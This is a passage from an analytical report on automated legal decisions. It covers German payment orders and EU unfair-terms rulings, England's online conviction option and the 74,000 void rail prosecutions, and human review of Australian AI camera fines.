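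**5. The second objection.** Jonas has another two weeks after the court serves the enforcement order. Again, he needs no reason.

**6. Transfer to a judge.** Once Jonas objects, the case can move to an ordinary court. The gym must then explain and support its claim, and a judge handles the case like any other lawsuit.

The two objections differ in ways that matter to someone who reacts late:

| | Objection to the payment order | Objection to the enforcement order |
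|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Two weeks, but later objections can still count | Two weeks, strictly |
| Reasons required | No | No |
| Transfer to the trial court | If either party asks for it | Automatic |
| Enforcement in the meantime | Not possible | Possible unless a court suspends it |

A few rules keep unsuitable claims out of the procedure. For example, a lender can't use it for a consumer loan if the annual interest rate was more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate when the parties signed the contract. The lender enters the interest rate and the contract date on the form, so a computer can apply this rule. The legislature addressed its concern about exploitative loans by setting a numerical limit, so no judge has to decide whether a particular loan is exploitative.

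### Why silence can stand in for a judge

The computer gives the gym's €480 claim legal effect because Jonas had the chance to dispute it and didn't. It doesn't decide whether he owes the money. This task is much easier to automate than judging evidence, since the program only has to check whether an objection arrived in time.

Civil law gives people a lot of freedom over their own money. Jonas may pay a bill he considers unfair to avoid an argument, and a court wouldn't stop him. Many debtors also know that they owe the money but don't have it. A hearing before a judge would take up both sides' time and probably end the same way.

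Default judgments in ordinary lawsuits also rest on the defendant's silence, but a German judge first checks that the claimant's version of events, if true, would justify the claim. The payment order procedure omits this check as well. If the gym charged Jonas a penalty that no court would uphold, the computer could not detect the problem.

The main objection is that silence doesn't always mean agreement. Jonas might be ill, read little German or be too frightened to open letters from a court. He might think calling the gym to complain is enough. German law can treat a letter in his mailbox as served even if he never reads it.

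Some of these situations have remedies. If Jonas no longer lived at the address, the service would normally be invalid and the deadline wouldn't start to run. If he missed the deadline through no fault of his own, for instance because he was in hospital, he could ask the court to accept a late objection, generally within two weeks of the obstacle ending and within a year of the deadline. But he would have to know about these remedies, and misunderstanding the letter is usually a weak excuse for missing the deadline.

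A low objection rate doesn't show that the claims are correct. Suppose a court issues 1,000 payment orders and 100 debtors object. If 3% of the other 900 had a good defence, 27 people could face enforcement for money they didn't owe, and the court wouldn't know. To detect such mistakes, someone would have to investigate a random sample of the cases in which the debtor didn't object.

The defective default judgments found in Los Angeles suggest that this concern is realistic, but the Los Angeles and German procedures differ too much to estimate Germany's error rate from the Los Angeles one.

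A company that files thousands of claims can also learn that few debtors object and add a doubtful fee to each claim. In the 1980s, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed borrowers to stop enforcement of payment orders for excessively expensive loans, but only in exceptional cases where the lender could have recognised that a judge would have rejected the claim. This remedy helps only borrowers who go to court after the order has become final.

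### The EU Court and unfair terms

EU consumer law limits the effect of a consumer's silence. Under the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. A term that wasn't individually negotiated is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The EU Court of Justice has repeatedly held that courts must be able to check for such terms even if the consumer doesn't ask.

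The first major case on payment orders was *Banco Español de Crédito* (C-618/10), in 2012. A Spanish bank claimed about €29,000 from a man who had borrowed €30,000 to buy a car. The contract set interest on late payments at 29%. Spanish law didn't let the court assess whether that term was fair unless the debtor objected. The EU Court ruled that the national court must be able to do so without an objection if it has the necessary facts and law before it. The judges reasoned that consumers might not object because they had little time, feared the costs or didn't know their rights.

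*Finanmadrid* (C-49/14), decided in 2016, concerned the later stage of enforcement. A Spanish court official had closed a payment order case after the debtors failed to object, and no judge had looked at the contract. Spanish law then prevented the enforcement judge from checking it. The Court held that this was incompatible with the directive because a creditor could collect the money without any judge ever examining the terms.

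Two 2018 rulings dealt with who checks and how easily a consumer can object. In *EOS KSI Slovensko* (C-448/17), Slovak law left the check to a court official who was not a judge. Consumers had 15 days to object and had to give reasons, and there was no automatic check at enforcement. The Court found this combination insufficient. In *Profi Credit Polska* (C-176/17), a lender relied on a promissory note, so the Polish court didn't see the loan contract. The consumer had two weeks to object, and had to set out a defence and pay three times as much in court fees as the lender. The Court again found the protection inadequate.

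In 2019, the Court held in *Bondora* (C-453/18 and C-494/18) that a court handling a European payment order, which is used for cross-border debts, may ask the creditor for the contract terms behind the claim. *SPV Project 1503* (C-693/19 and C-831/19), decided in 2022, concerned Italian payment orders that had become final because the consumers hadn't objected. The Court held that the enforcement judge must still be able to check the terms if no court had explicitly done so.

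### What the rulings mean for full automation

Under these rulings, a court must be able to check a consumer contract at some point before the creditor gets the money, whether or not the consumer objects. The rulings don't require a judge to approve every payment order before it goes out.

In the German procedure, the computer never receives the gym's contract, and enforcement authorities normally don't re-examine the claim. None of the rulings above concerned this procedure, and objecting is easier than it was in Poland, because Jonas needs no reasons, pays no fee and gets two chances. But the Italian ruling suggests that an easy objection may not be enough if the consumer stays silent and no court has looked at the terms. It is therefore uncertain whether the procedure complies with EU law when the claim is against a consumer.

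Spain changed its law in 2015 so that a judge checks consumer contracts for unfair terms before the court demands payment. This limits Julià-Pijoan's proposal to merge the filing, admission and demand. The merged process could work for a debt between two companies, but in a consumer case the program would have to stop until a judge had checked the contract. Deciding whether a term is unfair also requires legal interpretation, which article 56 excludes from automation.

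Software could still help by comparing a contract with terms that courts have already rejected, but it probably couldn't replace the judge's check. The Slovak case makes it hard to argue that a program could be enough where a court official was not, at least if no judge checks the terms later.

A legislature that wants to keep automated orders for consumer debts could require a judge to review the claim before enforcement. The computer would send the order as it does now, and many debtors would pay or object. Before a bailiff took anything from the rest, the creditor would have to submit the contract and a judge would check its terms. This check would cover only claims that remained unpaid and undisputed, including those against debtors who never understood the letter. Consumers who paid an unfair charge straight away would still get no check unless they later sued to recover the money.

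## Online convictions without a magistrate in England and Wales

England and Wales has a law that would let someone get a criminal conviction by filling in an online form, with no magistrate looking at the case. Magistrates, most of them unpaid volunteers, are the judges who deal with less serious crimes. Like Germany's payment orders, the law is based on the idea that a case may not need a judge if nobody disputes it. However, the defendant has to plead guilty and agree to the penalty, not just stay silent.

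The law has been in force since November 2023, but apparently nobody has been able to use it. The offences it was meant for usually go to a single magistrate, who decides the case from the documents alone. In 2024 a judge found that more than 74,000 prosecutions under that procedure had the same legal fault, even though a magistrate had handled them.

### From charge to conviction

Section 3 of the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 created the "automatic online conviction option", which could be used when, for example, a train company accuses a passenger of travelling without a ticket.

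She can receive the offer only if she was at least 18 when charged and the offence is on a list that both Houses of Parliament have approved. The list can include only summary offences, which magistrates try without a jury, and only those that don't carry a prison sentence. The prosecutor must also have served her with a written charge and a notice about the ordinary procedure.

The offer is an electronic message, which must explain that if Leila intends to plead guilty, she may agree to be convicted and penalised online. The Act doesn't require it to describe possible defences or the effects of a criminal record. However, the Ministry of Justice said in a 2017 impact assessment that defendants would see the penalty and any other consequences before confirming. Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’* reports that the ministry also promised to set out the evidence in plain English and advise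 people to consult a lawyer or Citizens Advice, a free advice service.

Leila accepts by sending a message in which she pleads guilty and agrees to the conviction and the penalty. Her acceptance makes her guilty in law. The conviction counts as the decision of a named magistrates' court, even though nobody there has considered her case.

The fine and a surcharge are fixed in advance. The prosecutor decides how much compensation she owes, up to a maximum, and how much she must pay towards the cost of the prosecution, which the section does not cap. She then has 28 days to pay. If she declines the offer, a magistrate deals with her case from the documents alone or at a hearing.

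A magistrates' court can later set aside the conviction if it appears unjust. Leila or the prosecutor can ask for this, or the court can act on its own initiative, and the section sets no deadline. A single magistrate can set the conviction aside, but one who is inclined to refuse must pass the case to a larger panel, where both sides can speak. The court can also replace an unjust penalty. If it sets aside the conviction, the original charge remains valid, so the prosecution can start again.

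### The withdrawn penalties

The government proposed the first list of offences in *The Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), a set of draft regulations. It had six entries, four of them for local transport systems with their own rules:

| Offence | Fine | Surcharge (40% of fine) | Maximum compensation | Most a person could pay, before costs |
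|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valid ticket on a train | £66 | £26.40 | £10 | £102.40 |
| No valid ticket on the Tyne and Wear, Croydon, Manchester or Nottingham systems | £80 | £32 | £10 | £122 |
| Fishing with a rod and line without a licence | £123 | £49.20 | £10 | £182.20 |

These regulations never became law. UK Parliament's record of their progress, *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023), shows that the government presented the draft on 4 December 2023 and withdrew it on 23 January 2024. The record gives no reason for the withdrawal. The joint committee that checks such drafts for legal defects had not drawn Parliament's attention to any.

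Section 16H of the *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980*, which allows people to be convicted this way, was still in force in May 2026. But it applies only to offences named in regulations, and the government does not appear to have made any since the withdrawal. The option therefore appears to be unavailable in practice, and there are no figures on how many people would accept an online conviction, regret it or later ask a court to undo it.

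### The government's case

The main aim was to save court time. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (2024) argues that magistrates could concentrate on more serious cases and defendants would get a quicker result. It describes the chosen offences as straightforward and common, with enough past sentences to set a sensible standard fine.

The ministry also stressed that the option was voluntary. Defendants could still ask for a hearing, and those who accepted would have a short cooling-off period to change their minds. The Law Gazette reported that in a 2016 consultation, 59% of the 280 people and organisations that answered the question supported the principle.

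Legal Futures quotes the ministry's assurance that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm". This is a fair description of the fine. Ministers would set the amount, Parliament would approve it, and the software would look it up without predicting anything about Leila or comparing her with other defendants. The software wouldn't have to assess her intentions either, because failing to show a ticket is an offence even if the passenger wasn't trying to avoid paying.

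However, the expected savings were small. The memorandum predicted an initial income loss of £168,000, with savings only as the government added more offences. The ministry planned a review within two years with a view to adding them. The financial case therefore depended on extending the scheme beyond the simplest offences, which were the easiest to defend automating.

### Pleading guilty by mistake

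Suppose the only ticket machine at Leila's station was broken. *Northern Trains Ltd v Ballington*, from City, University of London, explains that the railway byelaws give her a defence if there was no working way to buy a ticket where she started her journey. But Leila knows she had no ticket, so she may well believe she is guilty and accept the conviction despite having a defence.

Transform Justice's *Briefing on the criminal justice aspects of the Judicial Review and Courts* (2021) suggests that such mistakes are common. The charity's earlier research on defendants without lawyers found that they didn't understand when they had a viable defence. Some pleaded not guilty despite overwhelming evidence, and so lost the sentence reduction for an early guilty plea. Free legal advice isn't available for offences this minor, and the official helpline explains the form but doesn't advise people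 on how to plead.

Some defendants would have more trouble than Leila. Nobody screens them for disabilities, and a person with an undiagnosed learning difficulty can't declare it on a form. Fair Trials' *Online guilty pleas* raises the same concern about people with limited English. The ministry responded by offering telephone and in-person help, but people will only ask for it if they realise they need it.

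A fixed fine is also harder on poorer people. A magistrate can adjust a fine to someone's income, while the online option would charge everyone the same. Kent Law Society objected that it wouldn't distinguish passengers who couldn't afford a ticket from those who chose not to buy one. Transform Justice also objects to letting the prosecutor decide the compensation, because the prosecutor is one side in the case. The draft's £10 limit made this a minor problem for train tickets, but a later list could have set a higher limit.

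Someone else could also enter the plea. Transform Justice found that people using the existing online plea form only had to confirm the name, address and date of birth already printed on it. The Act treats a message sent in the defendant's name as theirs, so a flatmate who opened the letter could plead guilty for them. The defendant would then have to ask a court to set the conviction aside.

Not all lawyers opposed the plan. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had "no objection in principle", but its president told the Law Gazette that the pilot offences would produce too few cases to test the system properly. When a parliamentary committee debated the bill in November 2021, one speaker complained that nothing in it guaranteed the testing the government had promised in 2016 (Parallel Parliament, *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting)*, 2021).

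### One magistrate, on the papers

Since 2015, magistrates have dealt with many minor offences through the Single Justice Procedure. The prosecutor posts a charge and the evidence to the defendant, who can plead guilty, plead not guilty or ask for a hearing. Unless the defendant pleads not guilty or asks for a hearing, one magistrate decides the case from the documents, with neither side present and no access for the public or press.

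The procedure covers adults and companies accused of summary offences that don't carry a prison sentence, so it has the same general limits as the online option. But the magistrate can consider the defendant's income and explanation, and must send the case to an ordinary hearing if a conviction on the papers would be inappropriate. If Leila admitted the offence but mentioned the broken machine, an attentive magistrate could stop the case.

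This procedure doesn't need the defendant's agreement. Transform Justice reported in 2021 that fewer than a third of defendants entered a plea, and that the courts convicted the rest in their absence. Nobody had researched why so many didn't reply. Some may never have received the letter, which goes by ordinary post without proof of delivery. When a defendant doesn't reply, the magistrate is the only person on the court's side who might spot a problem, and must do so without hearing from the defendant.

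### More than 74,000 unlawful prosecutions

Train companies in England and Wales can prosecute passengers themselves. A 2016 order lets them use the Single Justice Procedure, but only for a short list of "railway offences", most of them in byelaws. Over several years, four companies also used it for offences under the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which are not on the list.

Goldspring (2024) ruled on six test cases in *Northern Trains Limited v Mark Ballington & Jade Wylie*. Paul Goldspring, the Chief Magistrate, held on 15 August 2024 that the companies had no power to bring these charges in this way and that a single magistrate had no power to try them. He declared the six prosecutions void from the start. The same fault affected over 74,000 cases.

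The Independent reported that two of the companies, Northern and Greater Anglia, had together admitted to at least 35,000 of them. Scottish Legal News put the fines to be returned at up to £30 million. The courts service then had to search its records and write to everyone convicted.

Goldspring noted that some of the 74,000 passengers would undoubtedly have been found guilty if the companies had used the normal route, so the ruling doesn't mean they were all innocent. But the choice of law could matter a great deal to a passenger like Leila, because the defence for broken ticket machines is in the byelaws, not the 1889 Act.

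### Why nobody noticed

Goldspring's ruling covers how to correct the error but not how so many magistrates missed it. The procedure suggests some explanations.

The charges looked valid because failing to show a ticket under the 1889 Act is a summary offence with a maximum fine of £500 and no prison sentence, so it passed the general test for the procedure. It also closely resembles the byelaw offence, which the companies were allowed to prosecute this way. To find the fault, a magistrate would have had to check the 2016 order and notice that the 1889 Act was missing, and a magistrate who had already seen hundreds of identical charges had little reason to do so.

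Lack of legal advice is a less convincing explanation. According to *HMCTS Rolls Out Non Police Operating Model* (2024), a notice from the court staff union PCS, legal advisers used to comment on law and procedure whether or not the magistrate asked. Since 20 November 2023, one adviser has served up to three magistrates working separately at the same time, and comments only on request. The union called the change dangerous. But the unlawful rail cases had been going on for years before the change, so the earlier, more thorough arrangement had also failed to catch the fault.

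The problem finally came to light when complaints about the companies' use of the procedure led the Department for Transport to alert the Ministry of Justice, according to City, University of London. In one case reported by the BBC, a passenger whose local ticket machine was broken refused to plead guilty under the 1889 Act, and the company dropped the prosecution and settled for £3.50. It isn't clear whether his refusal helped to expose the wider problem.

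A simple rule-based program could have prevented all 74,000 cases by comparing each charge with the list and rejecting any that wasn't on it. A computer is better suited to this check than a tired magistrate. But if the programmers had made the same mistake as the train companies and added the 1889 Act to the list, the program would have let every case through. Someone would have needed to check the list against the law, ideally before the first prosecution. Because the error was the same in every passenger's file, reviewing the files one at a time was a poor way to find it.

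### What consent can replace

A guilty plea can make some of a magistrate's work unnecessary. Leila knows whether she had a ticket, and if she admits that she didn't, a magistrate usually has little reason to examine the evidence. Her active agreement is also better evidence than the silence of a German debtor, who may not have read the letter.

However, her agreement is weak evidence that she has no defence, and she may not have given it entirely freely. If contesting a penalty of about £100 means losing a day's pay to attend a hearing, accepting it can be cheaper even for someone who is innocent.

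Consent also can't make a prosecution lawful if it was unlawful from the beginning. Goldspring quotes an appeal judge as saying that "waiver cannot operate to confer jurisdiction", meaning that defendants can't give a court a power it lacks by agreeing to its decision. The rail convictions were void even for passengers who had pleaded guilty.

An online system could avoid some of these problems. Before showing Leila the guilty button, the form could ask whether she had been able to buy a ticket at her station, and send her case to a magistrate if she answered no. It could also send a magistrate the case of anyone who reported a low income. The system would then convict only people whose answers raised no known defence, although it would still miss defences that its designers hadn't thought of.

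### Reforms after the rail cases

The government held a consultation on private prosecutors, which closed in May 2025, in response to the rail cases and the Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office had prosecuted branch managers using faulty accounting data. Solicitors Journal's *Tough controls considered to regulate private prosecutors* lists proposals for a mandatory code of practice, inspections and accreditation. Prosecutors might also have to register with the courts service and publish data on their cases. In 2021 Transform Justice had complained that nobody inspected the organisations using the Single Justice Procedure and that none of them published such data.

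The Magistrates' Association, the professional body for magistrates, also wanted change. Its *Magistrates back reforms to the regulation of private prosecutors* defends the procedure as quick and efficient but asks for more outside scrutiny, better protection for vulnerable defendants and an independent regulator "with teeth".

More than a year after the consultation closed, the government had not decided which proposals to adopt. In *Private Prosecutions*, a minister's written answer to Parliament dated 10 June, Sackman (2026) said only that the response would come "in due course".

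## Cameras for phones and seatbelts in Australia

Several Australian states use roadside cameras to catch people who hold a phone while driving or don't wear a seatbelt properly. Software examines every passing vehicle, and people check the images it flags before the state sends a fine. The fine is based on a photograph and its interpretation and, unlike the English online conviction, doesn't require the driver to admit the offence.

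Public auditors in Queensland and Victoria have published figures for each stage of this work. In both states, only about four in every 100 flags ended in a fine. The figures are also relevant to New South Wales, where the transport department has reportedly proposed dropping the human check.

### From photograph to fine

Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads runs the state's programme through a contractor that owns the cameras and software, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). Cyber Daily's *Qld's AI cameras failed to make ethical checks* (2025) identifies Acusensus as the developer.

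The software assesses each photograph for phone and seatbelt offences. A contractor's employee then looks at a version of each flagged photograph, cropped to hide irrelevant details and protect people's identities. If the employee sees a possible offence, the case goes to the Queensland Revenue Office, part of the state treasury, where two people review it and decide whether to issue a fine. The driver can contest the fine in court. A mistake is expensive because the penalty for using a phone has been A$1,209 and four demerit points since July 2025, according to CarExpert's *Privacy concerns raised over unfair AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines*.

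Victoria has more stages, and the police make the final decision. The Department of Justice and Community Safety pays a company called Jenoptik Australia to run cameras on mobile trailers. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) describes what happens to each image:

1. Jenoptik's software scans it. If it finds no offence, it deletes the image immediately.
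2. A Jenoptik employee makes a first check of the flagged images.
3. A team leader checks the whole camera session, for example whether the camera stood in the right place.
4. Two employees verify each image independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides. Images that leave the staff unsure can go to the police for an opinion.
5. Victoria Police decides whether someone committed an offence and, if so, issues the fine.

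Jenoptik's staff can also reject an image because they aren't confident about it. The company gave the auditors a photograph of a wallet as an example of something that looks like a phone.

### Four fines from every 100 flags

Queensland's figures cover 2024. Victoria's cover July 2023 to September 2025, when its cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles and the police issued 188,493 fines.

| | Queensland | Victoria, per 1,000 vehicles |
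|---|---|---|
| Examined by software | 208.4 million assessments | 1,000 vehicles |
| Flagged and sent to the contractor's staff | 2.7 million | 147 |
| Passed on to the revenue office or police | 137,000 | 7 |
| Fines | 114,000 | 6 |
| Fines per 100 flags | 4.2 | 4.1 |

If Victoria had fined people on the camera's flag alone, it would have sent out about 4.6 million fines, roughly one for every seven vehicles that passed a camera, instead of 188,493. Queensland would have issued 2.7 million instead of 114,000.

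Most of those extra fines would have been wrong or impossible to prove. Some of the other 96 people in every 100 may still have been guilty. Some of the rejected photographs were probably too unclear to use, and a Victorian team leader can reject an entire session because the camera was in the wrong place, even if many of the drivers were texting. The software's true precision is therefore a little higher than 4%. But a state can hardly fine someone based on a picture that its own staff can't interpret.

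The 4% figure is also low because the states set a low threshold for flagging, so that the software misses very little. The same software could be far more precise at a stricter setting. The states can use a low threshold because people check every flag, and the Queensland Audit Office notes that the large number of reviews lets staff check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves.

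The two columns aren't fully comparable either. Queensland counts assessments rather than vehicles, and the software can assess one photograph of a vehicle for both a phone and a seatbelt offence. If every vehicle were counted twice, Queensland's software would have flagged about 26 in every 1,000 vehicles, still far fewer than Victoria's 147. The two states use different contractors and probably different thresholds.

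The later checks also made a difference. Queensland's contractor rejected about 95% of the flags, and the revenue office then rejected another 23,000 cases, or one in six of those it received. If the office had accepted every case the contractor passed on, it would have issued 20% more fines. So its officials did more than approve the contractor's work, although we can't tell from their rejections how many errors they missed. Queensland's total of 114,000 fines includes some it later withdrew.

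### What a stricter threshold would cost

Automatic fines would need a much higher threshold, which would let some offenders go unfined. Neither auditor published the scores behind the flags, so the totals aren't enough to calculate how many.

The answer depends on how many valid fines the software can identify with few errors. For every 100,000 vehicles, Victoria's software produces about 14,700 flags, which lead to 600 fines. Suppose, as an invented example, that at a strict threshold it flagged only 303 vehicles, 300 of them correctly. The state could then drop human review and wrongly fine only three people, but it would lose half of its 600 valid fines. If the software were better at telling phones from wallets, the state might keep 500 of the valid fines with the same three errors.

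To work out the real figures, the department would need the software's score and the reviewers' final verdict for each past flag. It could then count the correct and incorrect flags above any threshold it was considering. A log of scores and verdicts would be enough, without photographs, but nobody could use it to check whether the reviewers were right.

The state could issue 303 fines automatically and still pursue the less certain cases by sending the other 14,397 flags to people as before. However, the first reviewer would still have to look at 98% of the images, because most of that job is rejecting pictures that show no offence. The saving would come later, when two employees and then the police examine a much smaller number of images, most of which end in a fine.

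The Victorian Auditor-General's Office points out that people would have fewer images to review at the first stage if the software rejected more of the harmless ones. A state could reduce the work this way and still have a person approve every fine.

The harm that the missed offences would do is also hard to estimate. Victoria's department didn't collect data on crashes linked to phones and seatbelts before the programme started, so the auditors couldn't tell how much the cameras contribute to road safety. According to a government website, the share of road users breaking these laws fell from 0.69% in July–September 2023 to 0.47% in the same months of 2025. But in surveys in both 2022 and 2024, 52% of people admitted using a phone while driving.

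An independent evaluation in Victoria found that the cameras catch many offences but change offenders' behaviour less than a police officer's fine or a court appearance does. This weakens the case for accepting more wrongful fines to catch every offender. But fewer fines would mean less revenue. The auditors estimate that the programme brought in around A$89 million in its first two years, which gives a government a financial reason to prefer a lower threshold for issuing fines than fairness would suggest.

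### The proposal in New South Wales

In July 2026 WhichCar, a motoring website, reported that Transport for NSW had proposed removing human verification from its phone and seatbelt cameras, which would make the whole process automatic, from the photograph to the penalty notice. The proposal was part of the state's road safety plan for 2026 and had not yet gone to the government for discussion. Critics compared it to Robodebt, an automated federal welfare debt recovery scheme that the Federal Court had found unlawful.

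The state's published rejection figures look much better than those from Queensland and Victoria. Collis (2026) reported in *AI road cameras rake in $100m as drivers fight fines* that the software flagged 85,328 potential seatbelt offences, which led to 72,104 fines, so reviewers rejected about 16%. Collis credits the numbers to "parliamentary data" without naming a document.

It is unclear what period the 72,104 fines cover. Collis attributes them to the first year of seatbelt enforcement, which began in July 2024, but also reports more than 126,000 seatbelt fines for the same year. The state's roads minister gave a similar total of 125,000 in the NSW Government's *A minister's plea* (2025). The 72,104 fines could be from the second half of 2024, which would fit the looser wording in McCowen's *Driver uses loophole to beat AI camera* (2026).

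A bigger problem is that the 84% may not be a share of everything the software flagged. If it were, the New South Wales software would be about 20 times as precise as Queensland's. A much stricter threshold in New South Wales could explain that gap. But 84% is also close to the share of cases that ended in fines at the last stage in Queensland and Victoria, which was 83% of those that reached Queensland's revenue office and about 86% of those that reached Victoria's police. The rate was higher in South Australia, where police issued notices for 2,544 (about 98%) of the 2,604 potential incidents that their adjudicator reviewed in one week of September 2024, according to South Australia Police's *Wake-up call for phone-wielding drivers* (2024).

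If someone had already removed the worst flags before the New South Wales count began, the 84% would measure the combined work of that person and the software, and would be weak evidence of how well the software works alone. Even if the software achieved the 84% alone, automatic fines at that threshold would have gone to over 13,000 people whom reviewers cleared.

The figures for phones are less clear. Collis writes that the state had released no comparable rejection figures for phones. Three months later, McCowen wrote that the authorities had to scrap 8,569 phone fines in 2024, about 5.5% of the total, after the software wrongly flagged drivers. It isn't obvious whether drivers had already received these fines. If they had, the human reviewers had missed the software's mistakes.

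At least one such mistake did. A driver near Byron Bay received a A$410 fine for a phone that was in a holder on the steering wheel. A court found the driver not guilty because the prosecution couldn't prove that the driver had touched the phone. The driver's lawyer, Avinash Singh, told Collis that his other recent cases included wallets, glasses cases and battery packs. Singh earns his living from contested fines, so his cases are a poor guide to how common the errors are, but Jenoptik also used a wallet as its example.

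### Facts outside the photograph

Some drivers get their fines overturned even though the software read the photograph correctly. Western Australia started using similar cameras in October 2025 and issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines in about six months. 4X4 Australia's *Heavy-handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals* reports that 3,381 drivers asked for a review by mid-April and 2,043 of them, or 60%, succeeded.

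By September 2026 the state had issued more than 81,000 seatbelt fines and overturned about 5,700, according to WhichCar. Police had trouble proving that drivers knew their passengers weren't wearing seatbelts properly. In some cases a child had put the strap under one arm for a moment, or a belt had slipped while a passenger reached for something. The police commissioner said prosecutors were dropping cases when the driver offered a reasonable defence.

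Better image recognition wouldn't solve this, because the photograph can't show what the driver knew. Someone has to ask the driver what happened on the back seat. The photograph also doesn't show medical or other exemptions. A commentary on Switzer, a business news site, described a Western Australian driver who had a seatbelt exemption but still received almost A$20,000 in fines. A computer could handle exemptions if it could check a list of exempt drivers before printing the notice.

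Some camera offences are easier to treat as routine decisions than others. A photo usually shows whether a driver is holding a phone. It also shows an unfastened seatbelt, but 88% of the seatbelt fines in New South Wales were for belts worn incorrectly. Judging those means deciding how the strap lies across someone's body and, for passengers, may also mean deciding who is to blame.

The 60% success rate in Western Australia applies only to the 6% of drivers who asked for a review. These drivers probably had better defences than the rest but, as with Germany's payment orders, the lack of a challenge doesn't show that the other fines were correct.

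In Canberra, about 13,000 seatbelt fines came into doubt because the legal document authorising the cameras covered phone offences, but officials had never added the word "seatbelt", according to the WhichCar report. The mistake went unnoticed from November 2025 until shortly before September 2026, and no photograph could have revealed it. As with the English rail prosecutions, the same legal fault affected every case. Around 6,500 drivers had already paid, and the authorities treat their cases as settled. Officials say the evidence itself is sound and that courts have upheld all 20 fines that drivers contested.

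### Images nobody sees

The software already clears drivers and deletes their images without human review. In Victoria, this happens for 853 of every 1,000 vehicles. In Queensland, the software cleared more than 205 million assessments in 2024. Transport for NSW told Collis that it usually deletes such images within an hour.

The New South Wales Ombudsman has used the phone cameras to explain that automated decision-making includes partial automation. Miller (2023), in *Avoiding and investigating automated maladministration*, calls them a great example of technology that filters cases. When the filter misses an offence, other road users bear the risk, although without the camera an officer probably wouldn't have seen the offence either.

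Most of the labour the software saves also comes from clearing these images automatically. Suppose a first look at an image takes 10 seconds. Checking all of Queensland's 208.4 million assessments by hand would take about 340 full-time employees, while checking only the 2.7 million that were flagged would take four or five. Even if both reviewers at the revenue office spent a full minute on each of their 137,000 cases, that would add fewer than three employees. These times are guesses, the estimates leave out training and supervision, and the Victorian auditors describe human review as slow and labour-intensive. Still, removing the remaining reviewers would save a state far less labour than introducing the filter did.

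There is no public figure for how many offenders the filter misses. In February 2025 a member of Queensland's parliament asked the transport minister for the false positive and false negative rates from the software's accuracy tests, and for the share of fines that drivers contested successfully. The minister's reply, in the Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), contains no figures and refers the matter to the Treasurer.

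If even one in 1,000 of the vehicles that Victoria's software cleared contained an offender, the software would have missed about 27,000 offences, or one for every seven fines. That might be acceptable, but it would be harder to defend if the errors were uneven. If the cameras had a worse view into lorries than into small cars, for example, some drivers could break the law with little risk of being caught.

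### Deleting images and testing the software

To measure what the software misses, someone has to look at images it has cleared. Victoria's privacy rules require the department and Jenoptik to delete exactly those images first. The time limits for pictures that show no offence are:

- 24 hours if the software rejected them
- 30 days if a person rejected them later
- six months if the department and Jenoptik need them for monitoring.

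The limits are reasonable because the cameras photograph millions of people in their cars, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The six-month exception gives the department time to take a sample and measure the current error rate. It is much less useful for comparing new and old versions of the software on the same pictures, or for letting an outside expert repeat a test two years later.

The department retrieves images from the cameras to check the software's accuracy, and its procedure allowed it to keep them indefinitely if it was using them to improve the software. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office found that this exception conflicted with the regulations and that the department had kept some test images for more than six months. Other images remained in emails and documents. Jenoptik's backup system kept everything for seven years. The company changed this in February 2026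 because of the audit.

The department said it had needed the test images to answer an information request the same office had made for another audit, on revenue from fines. The auditors replied that the department hadn't warned them this would mean keeping images too long. The department said it hadn't known it could refuse. It has since deleted the images.

A legislature could resolve the conflict by letting agencies keep a small, tightly restricted set of test images for longer. Agencies could also photograph volunteers holding phones, wallets and other objects, though staged pictures might be easier for the software than ordinary traffic on a wet night. Queensland's transport department audits the software every week to check that its results match human assessments and meet accuracy standards, but the state's auditors didn't publish what those checks found.

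### What the auditors found, and the replies

In Queensland, the main criticism was that the transport department had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment, which government policy has required since September 2024. The cameras were already in use by then, and the department had examined privacy, data security, discrimination and accountability in earlier assessments. The auditors wanted a complete assessment because the department couldn't otherwise be sure it had identified every risk.

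The auditors assessed how well the agencies managed the risks, not whether the system was ethical. Some reports overstated the findings, including Cyber Daily's, which said the cameras "did not meet ethical expectations". The auditors also praised the programme's clear responsibilities, regular oversight meetings and process for passing the revenue office's feedback to the contractor. The transport department accepted the recommendations and promised to complete the missing assessment by 31 December 2025.

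The Victorian auditors concluded that the process for verifying images and issuing fines worked as intended and reduced the risk of incorrect fines. Jenoptik and the police meet to discuss doubtful images, and Jenoptik uses the police decisions to improve its procedures. The police also bear the cost and risk if a driver goes to court, which the auditors considered an incentive to decide accurately. All these strengths depend on people reviewing the images, so they can't support removing the reviewers.

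The auditors were less satisfied with how the department supervised its contractor, Jenoptik. The department uses 21 performance indicators, including measures of how accurately the cameras, software and staff identify offences. For some of these, Jenoptik reports its own results and the department doesn't verify them. As long as the police review every potential offence, they have a chance to catch the contractor's mistakes. If fines were issued automatically, the contractor's figures could be the main evidence that the system worked.

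The department had also lost track of its software. In March 2024 it approved a change after an independent company ran tests, and Jenoptik tried the new version on two cameras. The department has no records of what happened after May 2024, so it couldn't be certain which version was in use until it approved another in December 2025. When people review the photographs, a bad version would mostly waste their time or miss offences. If fines were issued automatically, a driver who wanted to challenge one would need to know which version had assessed the photograph and how often that version was wrong.

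The Victorian Auditor-General's Office published formal responses from the department, Jenoptik and the police alongside its findings. The department agreed to verify Jenoptik's data and to stop keeping images for too long, but only partly accepted a recommendation to improve how it measures the programme's effect on road safety. The independent evaluation of whether the cameras have reduced crashes, injuries and deaths is due to finish in May 2027.

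## Automated traffic and parking fines in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities issue around 8 million traffic fines a year, most for offences detected by machines. Municipalities issue another 3 to 5 million parking fines using cars that scan number plates. A person approves the fine in both systems, yet the data protection authority estimates that more than one in ten of these parking fines is unjustified.

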